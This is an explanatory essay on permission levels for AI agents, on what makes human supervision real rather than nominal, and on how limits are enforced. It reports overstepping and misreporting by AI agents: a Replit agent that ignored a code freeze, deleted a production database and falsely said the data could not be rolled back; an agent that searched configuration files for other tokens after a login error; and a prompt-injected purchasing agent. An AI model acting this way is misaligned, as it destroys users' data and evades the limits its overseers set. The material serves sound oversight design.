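# Permission levels for AI systems, and how to tell real supervision from nominal supervision

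## Permission levels and what supervision has to do

A permission level defines which actions an AI system may take and what part a person plays in them. Organisations use permission levels to decide, for example, whether a coding agent may change files without asking, or whether an insurer's software may refuse a claim or only recommend a refusal. The levels range from systems that make suggestions and leave the rest to a person, to systems that act alone. At the levels in between, someone must approve, watch, correct or stop the system. That person is the supervisor, whatever their job title, and much of the subject concerns whether supervisors control what happens or only appear to.

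Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a program that writes code and runs commands, to tidy up a project. The agent prepares a command to delete a directory called "old_runs" and pauses at an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. The developer clicks "yes" and the agent deletes the directory. If it held temporary files, the click made no difference, because without a prompt the agent would have deleted them anyway. The click could have mattered only if the directory held something like the only copy of six months of measurements, and the developer would have noticed and refused. The value of the approval step therefore depends on whether the developer would refuse a harmful action, even if the agent never proposes one.

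Supervision is real if it reliably changes the outcome when the system is wrong, and nominal if it exists on paper but leaves outcomes as they would have been without it. A log of approvals looks the same in both cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), makes a similar distinction between meaningful human involvement, which improves decisions, and symbolic involvement, which is a formality. One of its examples is HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. This doesn't show whether their supervision was real or nominal, because the tool may often have been right. To determine that, we would need to know how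 often officers followed the tool when it was wrong.

Two tendencies make such agreement likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts that are nearly all harmless. Neither is visible in the paperwork, so anyone judging a scheme has to ask about its catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous actions that the supervisor stops. The override rate is instead the share of all proposals, right or wrong, that the supervisor rejects or changes. Organisations can estimate a catch rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases.

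### Capability, autonomy and permission

Capability is what a system can do with its model and the tools it can reach. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving, and whoever designs or deploys the system chooses how much it has. The developer's agent may be able to delete every file on the machine and still have no autonomy over deletion. An organisation can also let a weak system act alone, which is arguably more worrying.

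A permission level sets how much autonomy an agent has for particular actions. The same agent might read files freely, edit them subject to a later check, and delete them only after an approval prompt, so calling it "highly autonomous" means little without saying for which actions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent's autonomy separately from its action authority, which ranges from reading and advising, through creating and modifying content, to executing full transactions. A research agent that works unattended all night but can only read would score high on autonomy and low on authority, while a payments agent that waits for a signature before each transfer would score the reverse.

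The person's role also varies. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar, listed the main forms in a talk that appears in *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), the report of an interdisciplinary seminar. A person can approve each output (often called "human in the loop"), monitor the process and intervene if necessary ("human on the loop"), or examine an output afterwards, for instance when someone contests it.

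In practice, these arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If the agent needs approval to delete a directory and the developer is at lunch, the work is delayed but no files are lost. If the developer only watches, with a stop button, the directory may be gone by the time they return. Later review cannot prevent the deletion, but the developer can then restore the directory from a backup, if one exists, and change the instructions so that the next deletion is handled better. The EDPS concentrates on supervision during operation because that is the last point at which a person can step in before an output takes effect. Approval is the safest arrangement as long as the supervisor withholds it by default. A developer who clicks "yes" by habit loses that protection, and the log still records each click as consent.

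### Where graded levels came from

The idea of grading automation predates modern AI and comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do unfamiliar jobs unaided, so people and computers had to share the work. In one prototype at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt, start the sequence with a button, and take back control by pulling on the control stick or pressing "stop".

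Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that systems were either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale gave no guidance on design, but Sheridan and Verplank had never intended it as a design guide.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens turned the idea into a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. At level 5 of their version of the ladder, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves; at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto; at level 7 it acts and then informs the person; at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. They also split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each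 of these functions can have its own level. A hospital could therefore automate the reading of scans almost completely and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. Automation, they point out, changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. This matters for supervision because a doctor who used to read scans now has to judge a machine's reading, which may call for different skills.

The most familiar version of this idea is for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). SAE first issued it in 2014. According to the accompanying chart (SAE, 2021), the person in the driver's seat at Levels 0 to 2 is driving even with their feet off the pedals, and "must constantly supervise" the support features.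 At Level 3, the person must drive "when the feature requests". At Levels 4 and 5, the features never require the person to take over.

A Level 2 feature can already steer, brake and accelerate, so the step to Level 3 has as much to do with the person's duty as with what the car can physically do. The chart specifies that duty, but no scale of levels can establish whether an ordinary driver is able to supervise constantly, for hours, a car that nearly always drives well. Similarly, labeling an action "human approval required" doesn't establish whether the person approving it can supervise it effectively.

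### Four conditions for supervision that works

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a standard for filling that gap in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take supervision to be mainly for reducing risk. On their account, a supervisor needs four things to reliably avert a risk, and together these are enough: causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (the supervisor knows about the risk and the action), self-control (they can actually carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to).

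Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The developer lacks it if the prompt appears after the command has run, or if the agent, after being told "no", deletes the same files by another route. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options", citing a malfunctioning stop button as an example. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. Institutions can also produce pseudo-options. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS recounts that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

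Suppose now that the "no" works, but the prompt shows only a command and a path. The developer cannot tell that "old_runs" holds the only copy of the measurements, and so lacks epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to make the decision. That includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. The supervisor needs only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the supervision. Sometimes this means seeing the system's inputs as well as its outputs.

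Self-control here means being able to decide on any available course of action and follow through, which has little to do with willpower. A developer facing the two-hundredth permission prompt of the afternoon may be able to refuse and have all the facts on the screen, yet still approve the request before reading it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. The job itself is then at fault, and assigning a more diligent person may not fix it. Acting quickly does not by itself show a lack of self-control, and they attribute self-control even to a worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot would have injured a colleague.

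Finally, the developer may see the danger and approve anyway, because the work is due at six and checking would take an hour. The missing condition is fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme case of a racist who supervises a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Their more ordinary case is a personnel manager who must guard against unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite applicants who look less suitable on paper. Interface design has limited influence on supervisors' intentions. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from supervising badly, though motivating and satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely.

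The four conditions are a conceptual proposal that Sterz and colleagues did not test experimentally. Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" leave much open to interpretation, which they defend on the ground that a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of supervision. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not address how much of it a given setting needs. The boundaries between the conditions are also not entirely firm, since Langer and Sterz merged causal power and self-control into a single condition in a 2025 talk. The conditions are most useful for diagnosis. A low catch rate shows that supervision is failing, and the conditions suggest where to look for the cause. Checking each one also guards against the common mistake of supplying a stop button and assuming that the other conditions are met.

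### Control when nobody approves

Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective supervisor is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) also starts from responsibility but reaches a rather different account. It is about autonomous weapons, which governments and campaigners had agreed should remain under "meaningful human control" without having a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Having a person present could not be enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little.

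The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this account by extending the mechanism to include machines, and derive two necessary conditions.

They call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their test, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have behaved differently, and in the right way, if the facts or the reasons had been different. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error. Someone then found that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An agent that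 deletes every directory whose name begins with "old" may have an equally good record for months, but it fails the test because it responds to the name and not to whether anybody still needs the contents, which is what its owners care about.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The same person must have both kinds of understanding, but they can be far from the event. A drunk driver may be unable to make responsible choices at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility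 but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control in this case, because each group has only one of the two kinds of understanding. A company that buys an agent from a vendor and appoints one of its own staff as supervisor could easily create the same division.

The two accounts differ on systems that run with no supervisor present. One example is a nightly clean-up program that deletes only backed-up files it created itself. The engineer who built it knows its limits and accepts the blame if it fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could count the program as under meaningful human control, because they do not require anyone to approve each act or be involved around the time it happens. They add that people can improve tracking by simplifying the surroundings, for example by giving automated vehicles a separate lane. Under the four conditions, the program has no effective supervision because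 there is no supervisor at run time to assess, although Sterz and colleagues allow that the conditions could also apply to other roles, such as the engineer's.

Even so, the tracking account does not make supervision easy to avoid. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the suggestion that existing NATO targeting procedures would be enough to keep autonomous weapons under control. Those procedures would require a commander to weigh, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, the chance of enemy tampering and whether staff could switch it off in time, but the requirement is not evidence that commanders can do this.

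The accounts disagree more sharply about deliberate misuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They judge that the attack is under meaningful human control, since the weapon responds to her reasons and the outcome traces to her. An office equivalent would be a manager who has an agent delete audit records before an inspection and attentively approves each deletion. The manager is in control and is to blame, but by the standard of Sterz and colleagues the supervision has failed, because the manager's intentions do not fit the role. An organisation that wants its supervisors to prevent harm needs this stricter standard, while the tracking account is more useful for actions that a scheme lets a system take alone. The tracking account is harder to audit, because an inspector can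 test a stop button but must make a moral judgement about which reasons, and whose, a system ought to track.

### What the person is there for

Both accounts allow supervision to have aims other than preventing harm. In her talk, Lauber-Rönsberg listed human agency and accountability alongside reducing risk, and a supervisor may serve one of these aims without serving another.

Most schemes say supervision should catch errors, and supervision is real only if it can do so. Adding a person does not guarantee this. The EDPS cites a warning by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that a system combining a person and a machine can have the weaknesses of both, with the person slowing the machine and the machine's speed and rigidity keeping the person from making an informed decision.

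A person may also be there to explain decisions. Someone who has lost a benefit can ask a caseworker why, and may get an answer they can dispute. Sterz and colleagues treat accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, and expect it to make supervisors more attentive. But they also note that if supervisors have to file a report each time they override the system, those who doubt they could defend an override may let a bad output stand. Requiring reasons only when people disagree with the system could therefore lower the catch rate.

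Bearing responsibility is different, because an organisation can assign it on paper to someone who has no control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider such assignments morally unfair and difficult to enforce in court. The people concerned may not feel responsible either. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. This finding concerns what people felt rather than what they were answerable for, but supervisors who believe they can't affect the outcome have little reason to look closely.

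The remaining purpose is dignity. One objection to autonomous weapons is that it is wrong to leave a person's life or death to a machine, however advanced. People who accept this will not change their minds because the machine makes fewer mistakes, and some people feel the same, less absolutely, about decisions on their liberty or medical care. This purpose matters most when an organisation considers an automated reviewer, a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks a system's actions in place of a person. Such a reviewer might well stop more dangerous deletions than a tired developer does, and nobody's dignity depends on who approved the removal of temporary files. But if the same reviewer handles refused insurance claims, the claimant no longer has a person who considered the case and can answer for the refusal, even if the reviewer catches more errors.

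## Choosing levels and assigning actions to them

Anyone setting up a permission scheme has to define the levels and then decide which actions belong at each. Most published schemes concentrate on the levels. Some define them by the user's role, others by the authority an organisation grants, and others by the kind of decision.

### What each scheme leaves to a person

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) grades agents by the role of the user. It illustrates five roles with the same example, an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, and is asked to help someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An *operator* plans and carries out the research, and the agent helps when asked, for example by summarising a report. A *collaborator* edits the agent's plan, divides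 the work with it and can take over any task at any time. A *consultant* comments on the plan and the findings while the agent leads, and can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs a signature for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

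Liu and colleagues use these levels to score autonomy in their risk framework. The approver level is the natural choice for an agent that does long tasks, but it requires a separate list of consequential actions. Feng and colleagues treat how to identify such actions reliably and how to stop approvers from rubber-stamping as open questions.

At ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, grade what an organisation authorises. They call their five grades Allowed Autonomy Levels and give each a nickname:

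- **A1, "hands on":** the agent performs one bounded task each time a person calls it.
- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent analyses and recommends, and people carry out every action.
- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent carries out a workflow of several steps under supervision.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set goals and constraints, and the agent acts without approval of individual steps, some of which may be irreversible.
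- **A5, "mind off":** people set policies, and the agent makes and executes decisions within them.

Reviewers first rate the system's capability on a parallel scale, and that rating caps the level it can receive. They then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the application. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could technically work at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at A3, but the company keeps it at A2, where it only advises, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

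Each action at level A3 must have human approval, be reversible, or include some way to limit the damage. One A3 system may therefore need a person's approval for every step while another needs none, and anyone judging a deployment would need to know which kind it is.

China's policy guidelines on agents, issued on 8 May 2026 by the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies, call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make autonomously. Users must keep the right to know about autonomous decisions and the final authority over them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the guidelines in full. The Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists privacy leaks,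 unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour as the risks behind the policy.

The reserved tier is useful because a scale that runs from suggesting to acting alone has no obvious place for decisions an agent may never make. However, the guidelines don't assign particular decisions to the tiers. Geopolitechs asks, for instance, whether an agent may make payments, delete files or submit government forms. It is also unclear what final authority means for an autonomous payment that has already gone through. The user's authority is nominal if they can neither veto the payment beforehand nor recover the money afterwards.

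### Grading actions instead of systems

A single permission level for a whole system is usually too coarse. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, describes an agent that removes phishing emails from staff mailboxes. It can read every mailbox safely, but one wrong deletion can permanently remove a legitimate message. If one level covered both actions, someone would have to either approve thousands of harmless reads or leave the deletions unsupervised. Zeltser therefore sets autonomy separately for each kind of action, such as reading, sending or deleting. Agent software can support this. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust by task, tool and policy.

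Giving a whole system a single level can also rank systems in the wrong order of risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) rates a fully autonomous, read-only agent as less risky than an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval, although access to sensitive data can change that ranking.

Four properties of an action matter most for its level. The first is severity, which is how much harm the action does if it is wrong. The second is reversibility, which is whether someone can undo the action without too much effort or expense. Hsu and colleagues use reversibility to order twelve classes of action, from reading and drafting, through internal records and messages to customers, to moving money and changing access rights. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) stresses that reversibility does not depend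 on who authorises the action. For example, a wire transfer is just as hard to reverse when a manager has signed it.

Reach is how many people, systems and later actions a mistake affects. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A vendor hides an instruction in its catalogue page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and overpays by a fifth on forty orders before the monthly review, though any one of those orders would look like a small error.

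An action is easy to check if a supervisor can tell whether it is right in the time available. People can check the drilling data that one ExxonMobil system repairs against an independent record, but judging the other system's recommendations about a well takes engineering experience. When the supervisor can't evaluate an action, it may be better to leave the whole decision to an expert or to limit the damage the agent can do.

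### When asking is worth the cost

These properties can be combined in a rule for deciding when an agent should ask. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *h* the chance that the person catches a wrong action, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the loss occurs only when the action is wrong and the person misses it, so the expected cost is *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L*, plus *c*. Asking is cheaper when the difference in expected loss exceeds the cost of asking:

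*p* × *L* × *h* > *c*

Severity, reversibility and reach all affect *L*. Ease of checking affects *c* and *h*, where *h* is the supervisor's catch rate for that kind of action.

Suppose an agent gets one action in a thousand wrong, its supervisor catches half of those errors, and each request for approval takes $2 of the supervisor's time. Asking for approval saves an expected $50 if a wrong action would lose $100,000, but only 25 cents if it would lose $500. Asking is therefore worth the supervisor's time only when a wrong action would lose more than $4,000.

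The numbers will often be guesses, but these two answers don't depend on exact figures. For the $100,000 action, asking is worth the cost as long as the supervisor catches more than 2% of errors. For the $500 action, even a supervisor who caught every error would save only 50 cents.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, trace the idea of weighing an interruption against its benefit to work by Horvitz in 1999. A common alternative is a set of thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that an agent asks if its chance of success is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. This rule is easier to program and needs no estimate of *h*, but it treats all irreversible actions alike, so an agent would have to ask before sending a one-line email to confirm a meeting.

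The expected-loss rule only compares asking with acting alone, and sometimes neither is acceptable. In the $100,000 example, the supervisor still misses half of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of $50 on top of the $2 for asking. If having the agent do the job is worth less than $52, the organisation should not give it the job, with or without a prompt.

The rule also assumes that a person never makes things worse. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) drops this assumption for a robot choosing a repair after a failure. The human's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, its expected loss is 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The same applies to approvals,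 where a supervisor who refuses many correct actions causes losses that should be included in *c*.

Errors can also spread. The forty bad orders came from one misread page, so *L* has to include everything that follows from a mistake until someone notices it. Darapaneni and colleagues model this by letting the harm per unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Suppose an action's expected harm, before any spread, is 80% of the cost of reviewing it. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review nothing. At the rate of spread they choose for illustration, it is to review about 92% of actions. They acknowledge that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real system.

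Most importantly, *h* falls as the number of prompts rises. Suppose the agent asks about one $100,000 action a day, and someone adds a hundred prompts for $500 actions. If the extra prompts reduce the catch rate from 50% to 10%, they save $5 but use $200 of the supervisor's time, and the value of the one important prompt falls from $50 to $10.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who was perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews and then got steadily worse. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult to judge. When the reviewer stayed reliable for 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw every action, and 42% if the reviewer saw 64% of all actions. Turan assumed this decline rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation can't determine how many prompts are too many for a real supervisor.

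An organisation therefore can't set prompts one at a time. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for agents that rely on one person for missing information. No policy that ranks each agent's question separately is optimal, because how much is lost by answering one depends on which others are waiting. In practice, the organisation has to decide how many prompts a supervisor can handle properly and reserve them for the actions with the highest *p* × *L* × *h*.

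### Levels for one coding agent

The table assigns actions of the developer's coding agent to four levels. At "alone", the agent acts and keeps a log. At "alone, then review", the agent acts and a person examines the result afterwards. At "approval", the agent waits for approval before acting. At "person only", the agent may not take the action. The assignments are illustrative, and a team with better backups or more sensitive data would move some actions to other levels.

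| Action | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's source code | Alone | Reading changes nothing, and this code holds no passwords. |
| Edit files on a branch (a separate copy of the code) | Alone, then review | The old version survives, and the developer can compare the two. |
| Delete temporary files that the agent made in this session | Alone | The agent can make them again. |
| Delete any other file or directory | Approval | It may be the only copy, which the name may not reveal. The prompt should show the contents and any backup. |
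| Open a file of customer records | Approval | A later leak would affect many people, and nobody could undo it. |
| Install a package from the internet | Approval | The package may contain harmful code that runs with the agent's access. |
| Merge a branch into the shared code | Approval | Colleagues build on the change, so it becomes harder to remove. |
| Buy computing time | Alone up to $50 a day, approval above that | The cap keeps the loss far below the $4,000 break-even point. |
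| Email a customer | Approval | Nobody can recall the message, and the developer can check it in a minute. |
| Release a new version to all customers | Approval | One error reaches everyone at once. |
| Change its own permissions or erase its logs | Person only | One mistake could remove every other limit in the table. |

Deletion appears twice because, as with "old_runs", the harm depends on what the agent deletes. The actions in the rows for computing time and temporary files don't need prompts because there are limits on what can go wrong, but this works only if software enforces those limits.

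Existing practice follows a similar pattern. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", written instructions for how coding agents should repeat and check their work. Of these, 36% include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial, external or in production (the live system that customers use). Singapore's media and technology authority, IMDA, advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

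### Why grade at all

Assigning actions to different permission levels takes more effort than requiring approval for everything or for nothing. The main argument for doing it is that oversight should be proportionate to risk, because attention spent on harmless actions is not available for dangerous ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several sources now recommend graduated autonomy as a response to approval fatigue.

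Grading also makes it clearer who answers for a failure. Zheng and colleagues note that as levels rise, failures come less from how the agent executes a step and more from the goals, constraints and policies people gave it. At A3 a supervisor might have stopped the bad step, but at A4 nobody was watching individual steps, so investigators turn to whoever set the constraints. They conclude that no agent should operate above the level of accountability the organisation is prepared to accept. Zeltser puts this into practice by recording, for each workflow, a named person who answers for the agent's actions and the date the permission expires.

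Levels also let an organisation learn before it commits. ExxonMobil's drilling-data system could start at A2, where it only recommends repairs and engineers see how good its recommendations are. Once the company has better ways to reverse a repair, it could move the system to A3, and move it back if conditions get worse. This is an advantage only if the company bases these moves on evidence rather than on how much time has passed.

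### What grading can miss

Actions that are harmless individually can be harmful in sequence. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, think such combinations are difficult to prevent because agents' actions are unpredictable. For example, a coding agent with permission for each step might read a test file containing customer names, copy it into a bug report and publish the report. Hsu and colleagues describe a system of several agents in which one retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it, although no agent could do all three alone. They classify the system by what the agents can do together.

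For a single agent, an action's permission level can depend on what happened earlier. For example, an agent that has opened customer data may need approval for anything it then sends outside. This is a substantial improvement, but it covers only the combinations of actions someone has anticipated. A checkpoint at the last irreversible step covers more combinations, provided the supervisor can see what the agent did before it.

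A second weakness is that people misjudge reversibility. Zheng and colleagues call the repairs in their drilling-data system reversible, but warn that an uncontrolled repair job can silently introduce errors. Someone has to notice an error before they can reverse it, and by then other systems may have used the bad data. Reversibility can also depend on facts outside the action. For example, deleting "old_runs" is reversible only if a recent backup succeeded.

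A command's risk also isn't clear from how it looks. Turan included commands that look alarming but only delete files a computer can download again, and others that permanently discard a programmer's unsaved work. Three language models, given different instructions to simulate reviewers, often disagreed about the 125 actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45. Human reviewers may agree more or less often, but a team should expect some disputes and settle them before an agent encounters those cases. When in doubt, the team can test whether an action is reversible by trying to reverse it.

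The third objection is that a label can suggest control that is absent. In Hsu and colleagues' T2 tier, a person approves every material action. Hsu and colleagues do not accept the software's settings as proof that this happens. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, they reclassify the system as T3, where the agent handles the whole task and a person is only a fallback. Levels can also change without the organisation deciding to change them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

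Certification would not fully solve this problem. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent can operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer submits the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher, and the certifier runs its own tests. The developer must renew the certificate if the tools or environment change. To determine the level, Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on a set of tasks, first with no help and then with gradually more involvement from a standby user, until it reaches a required success rate.

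A certificate of this kind would give a company buying an agent useful independent evidence that the agent pauses when it should, but it would not provide any about the person who responds. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests that treat an agent as less dangerous because it needs help. They argue that if the agent needs only a simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an agent that acts alone.

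### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". On their scale, each level gives the system more control. A model may first choose between paths that developers wrote, then choose which tools to use and with what inputs, and then decide which steps to take and when to stop. People still determine which functions exist at all of these levels, whereas a fully autonomous agent can create new ones.

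"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" reviews products, research and industry surveys, and assesses how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security. It concludes that risks to people rise with autonomy. The reason is clearest for security. Developers can block a dangerous route, such as communication with outsiders, while they control the code an agent can use, but an agent that writes and runs its own code may open a route that nobody foresaw. Safety is similar, since people can only write guardrails for processes they have thought of. Mistakes can also cascade through later steps with nobody there to stop them.

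Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is good evidence for keeping people involved in such decisions, but the people who caught the error had independent information. An officer with only the faulty display and an approval button would have been much less useful.

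The argument rests on analysis and examples, not on measured rates of harm. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy, although they say agents become more helpful and flexible as autonomy rises. Supporters of full autonomy expect benefits such as a better understanding of human intelligence and a counterweight to human error. Some also think artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control over such systems too.

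Another reply is to accept most of their argument but deny that adding a person always makes a system safer. Hsu and colleagues describe a tier, T4, in which an agent acts without approval inside strict limits. Software blocks everything outside those limits, and if the agent can't continue, it goes into a safe state that its operators have tested. They argue that such a system, if well designed, may be safer than one that relies on an unreliable human fallback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports both parts of this reply, warning that having a person in the loop is often impractical and subject to automation bias, and recommending restrictions on what agents can affect.

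With the numbers from the earlier example, an agent that may pay invoices of up to $200 without approval, and is wrong once in a thousand payments, has an expected loss of at most 20 cents per payment. If another agent with the same error rate may pay any amount after approval, and its tired supervisor catches one wrong payment in twenty, the expected loss on a $100,000 invoice is $95.

This reply conflicts less with Mitchell and colleagues than it seems to. An agent with a $200 limit works within predefined constraints, so it is not fully autonomous by their definition. They also favour semi-autonomous systems, but want people to keep some control over them. The disagreement is about whether people can exercise enough control in advance, by setting limits, or must also be present while the agent works.

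Bounded autonomy also limits what the agent can get done. The $200 agent is safer partly because it does less, and someone still has to pay the $100,000 invoice. A supervisor needs to read that invoice before approving it, and has more time to do so because small payments no longer require approval.

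## Enforcing the limits of a level

A limit on an AI system can be an instruction to the model or a restriction in the software around it. If a developer writes "never delete customer records" in a coding agent's instructions, the agent will usually comply, but it can still delete them. If the developer gives the agent a read-only database login, the database blocks any deletion the agent attempts.

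In July 2025, SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. SaaStr declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. The agent kept changing code, then deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and a similar number of companies. It could do this without special access because the platform used a single database for both development and live data.

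The agent also wrongly said that the data could not be rolled back, but SaaStr's founder recovered it by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that such a deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", as Fortune (2025) reported. He announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode for planning with the agent without risking live code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy and cannot modify the original. Its changes to the structure of the development database can still reach production when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags those that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

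Replit could have responded with a firmer instruction, but instructions can fail in several ways. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may go further than the user wanted, or misjudge what an action will affect. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that it reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. A read-only login works in all four cases because it blocks changes regardless of why the agent attempts them. Instructions are still useful because they take little effort to write and cover situations that nobody has written a rule for, but they should not be the only protection against a serious loss.

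### One deletion through five layers

Suppose a company lets its coding agent read the live customer database but not change it. A developer asks the agent why one customer appears twice in a sales report. The agent finds a duplicate record and, without being asked, tries to delete it.

The agent's credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access to other systems. Under the principle of least privilege, each credential should allow only what the task requires. Here that means a read-only login, so the database would reject the deletion. This protection fails if the agent can find a better credential. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that got a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The company therefore has to consider every credential the agent can reach, including those nobody meant it to use. Credentials are also imprecise.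 If the agent's job included removing duplicates, its login would have to permit deletion, and the database would then let it delete genuine customers' records too.

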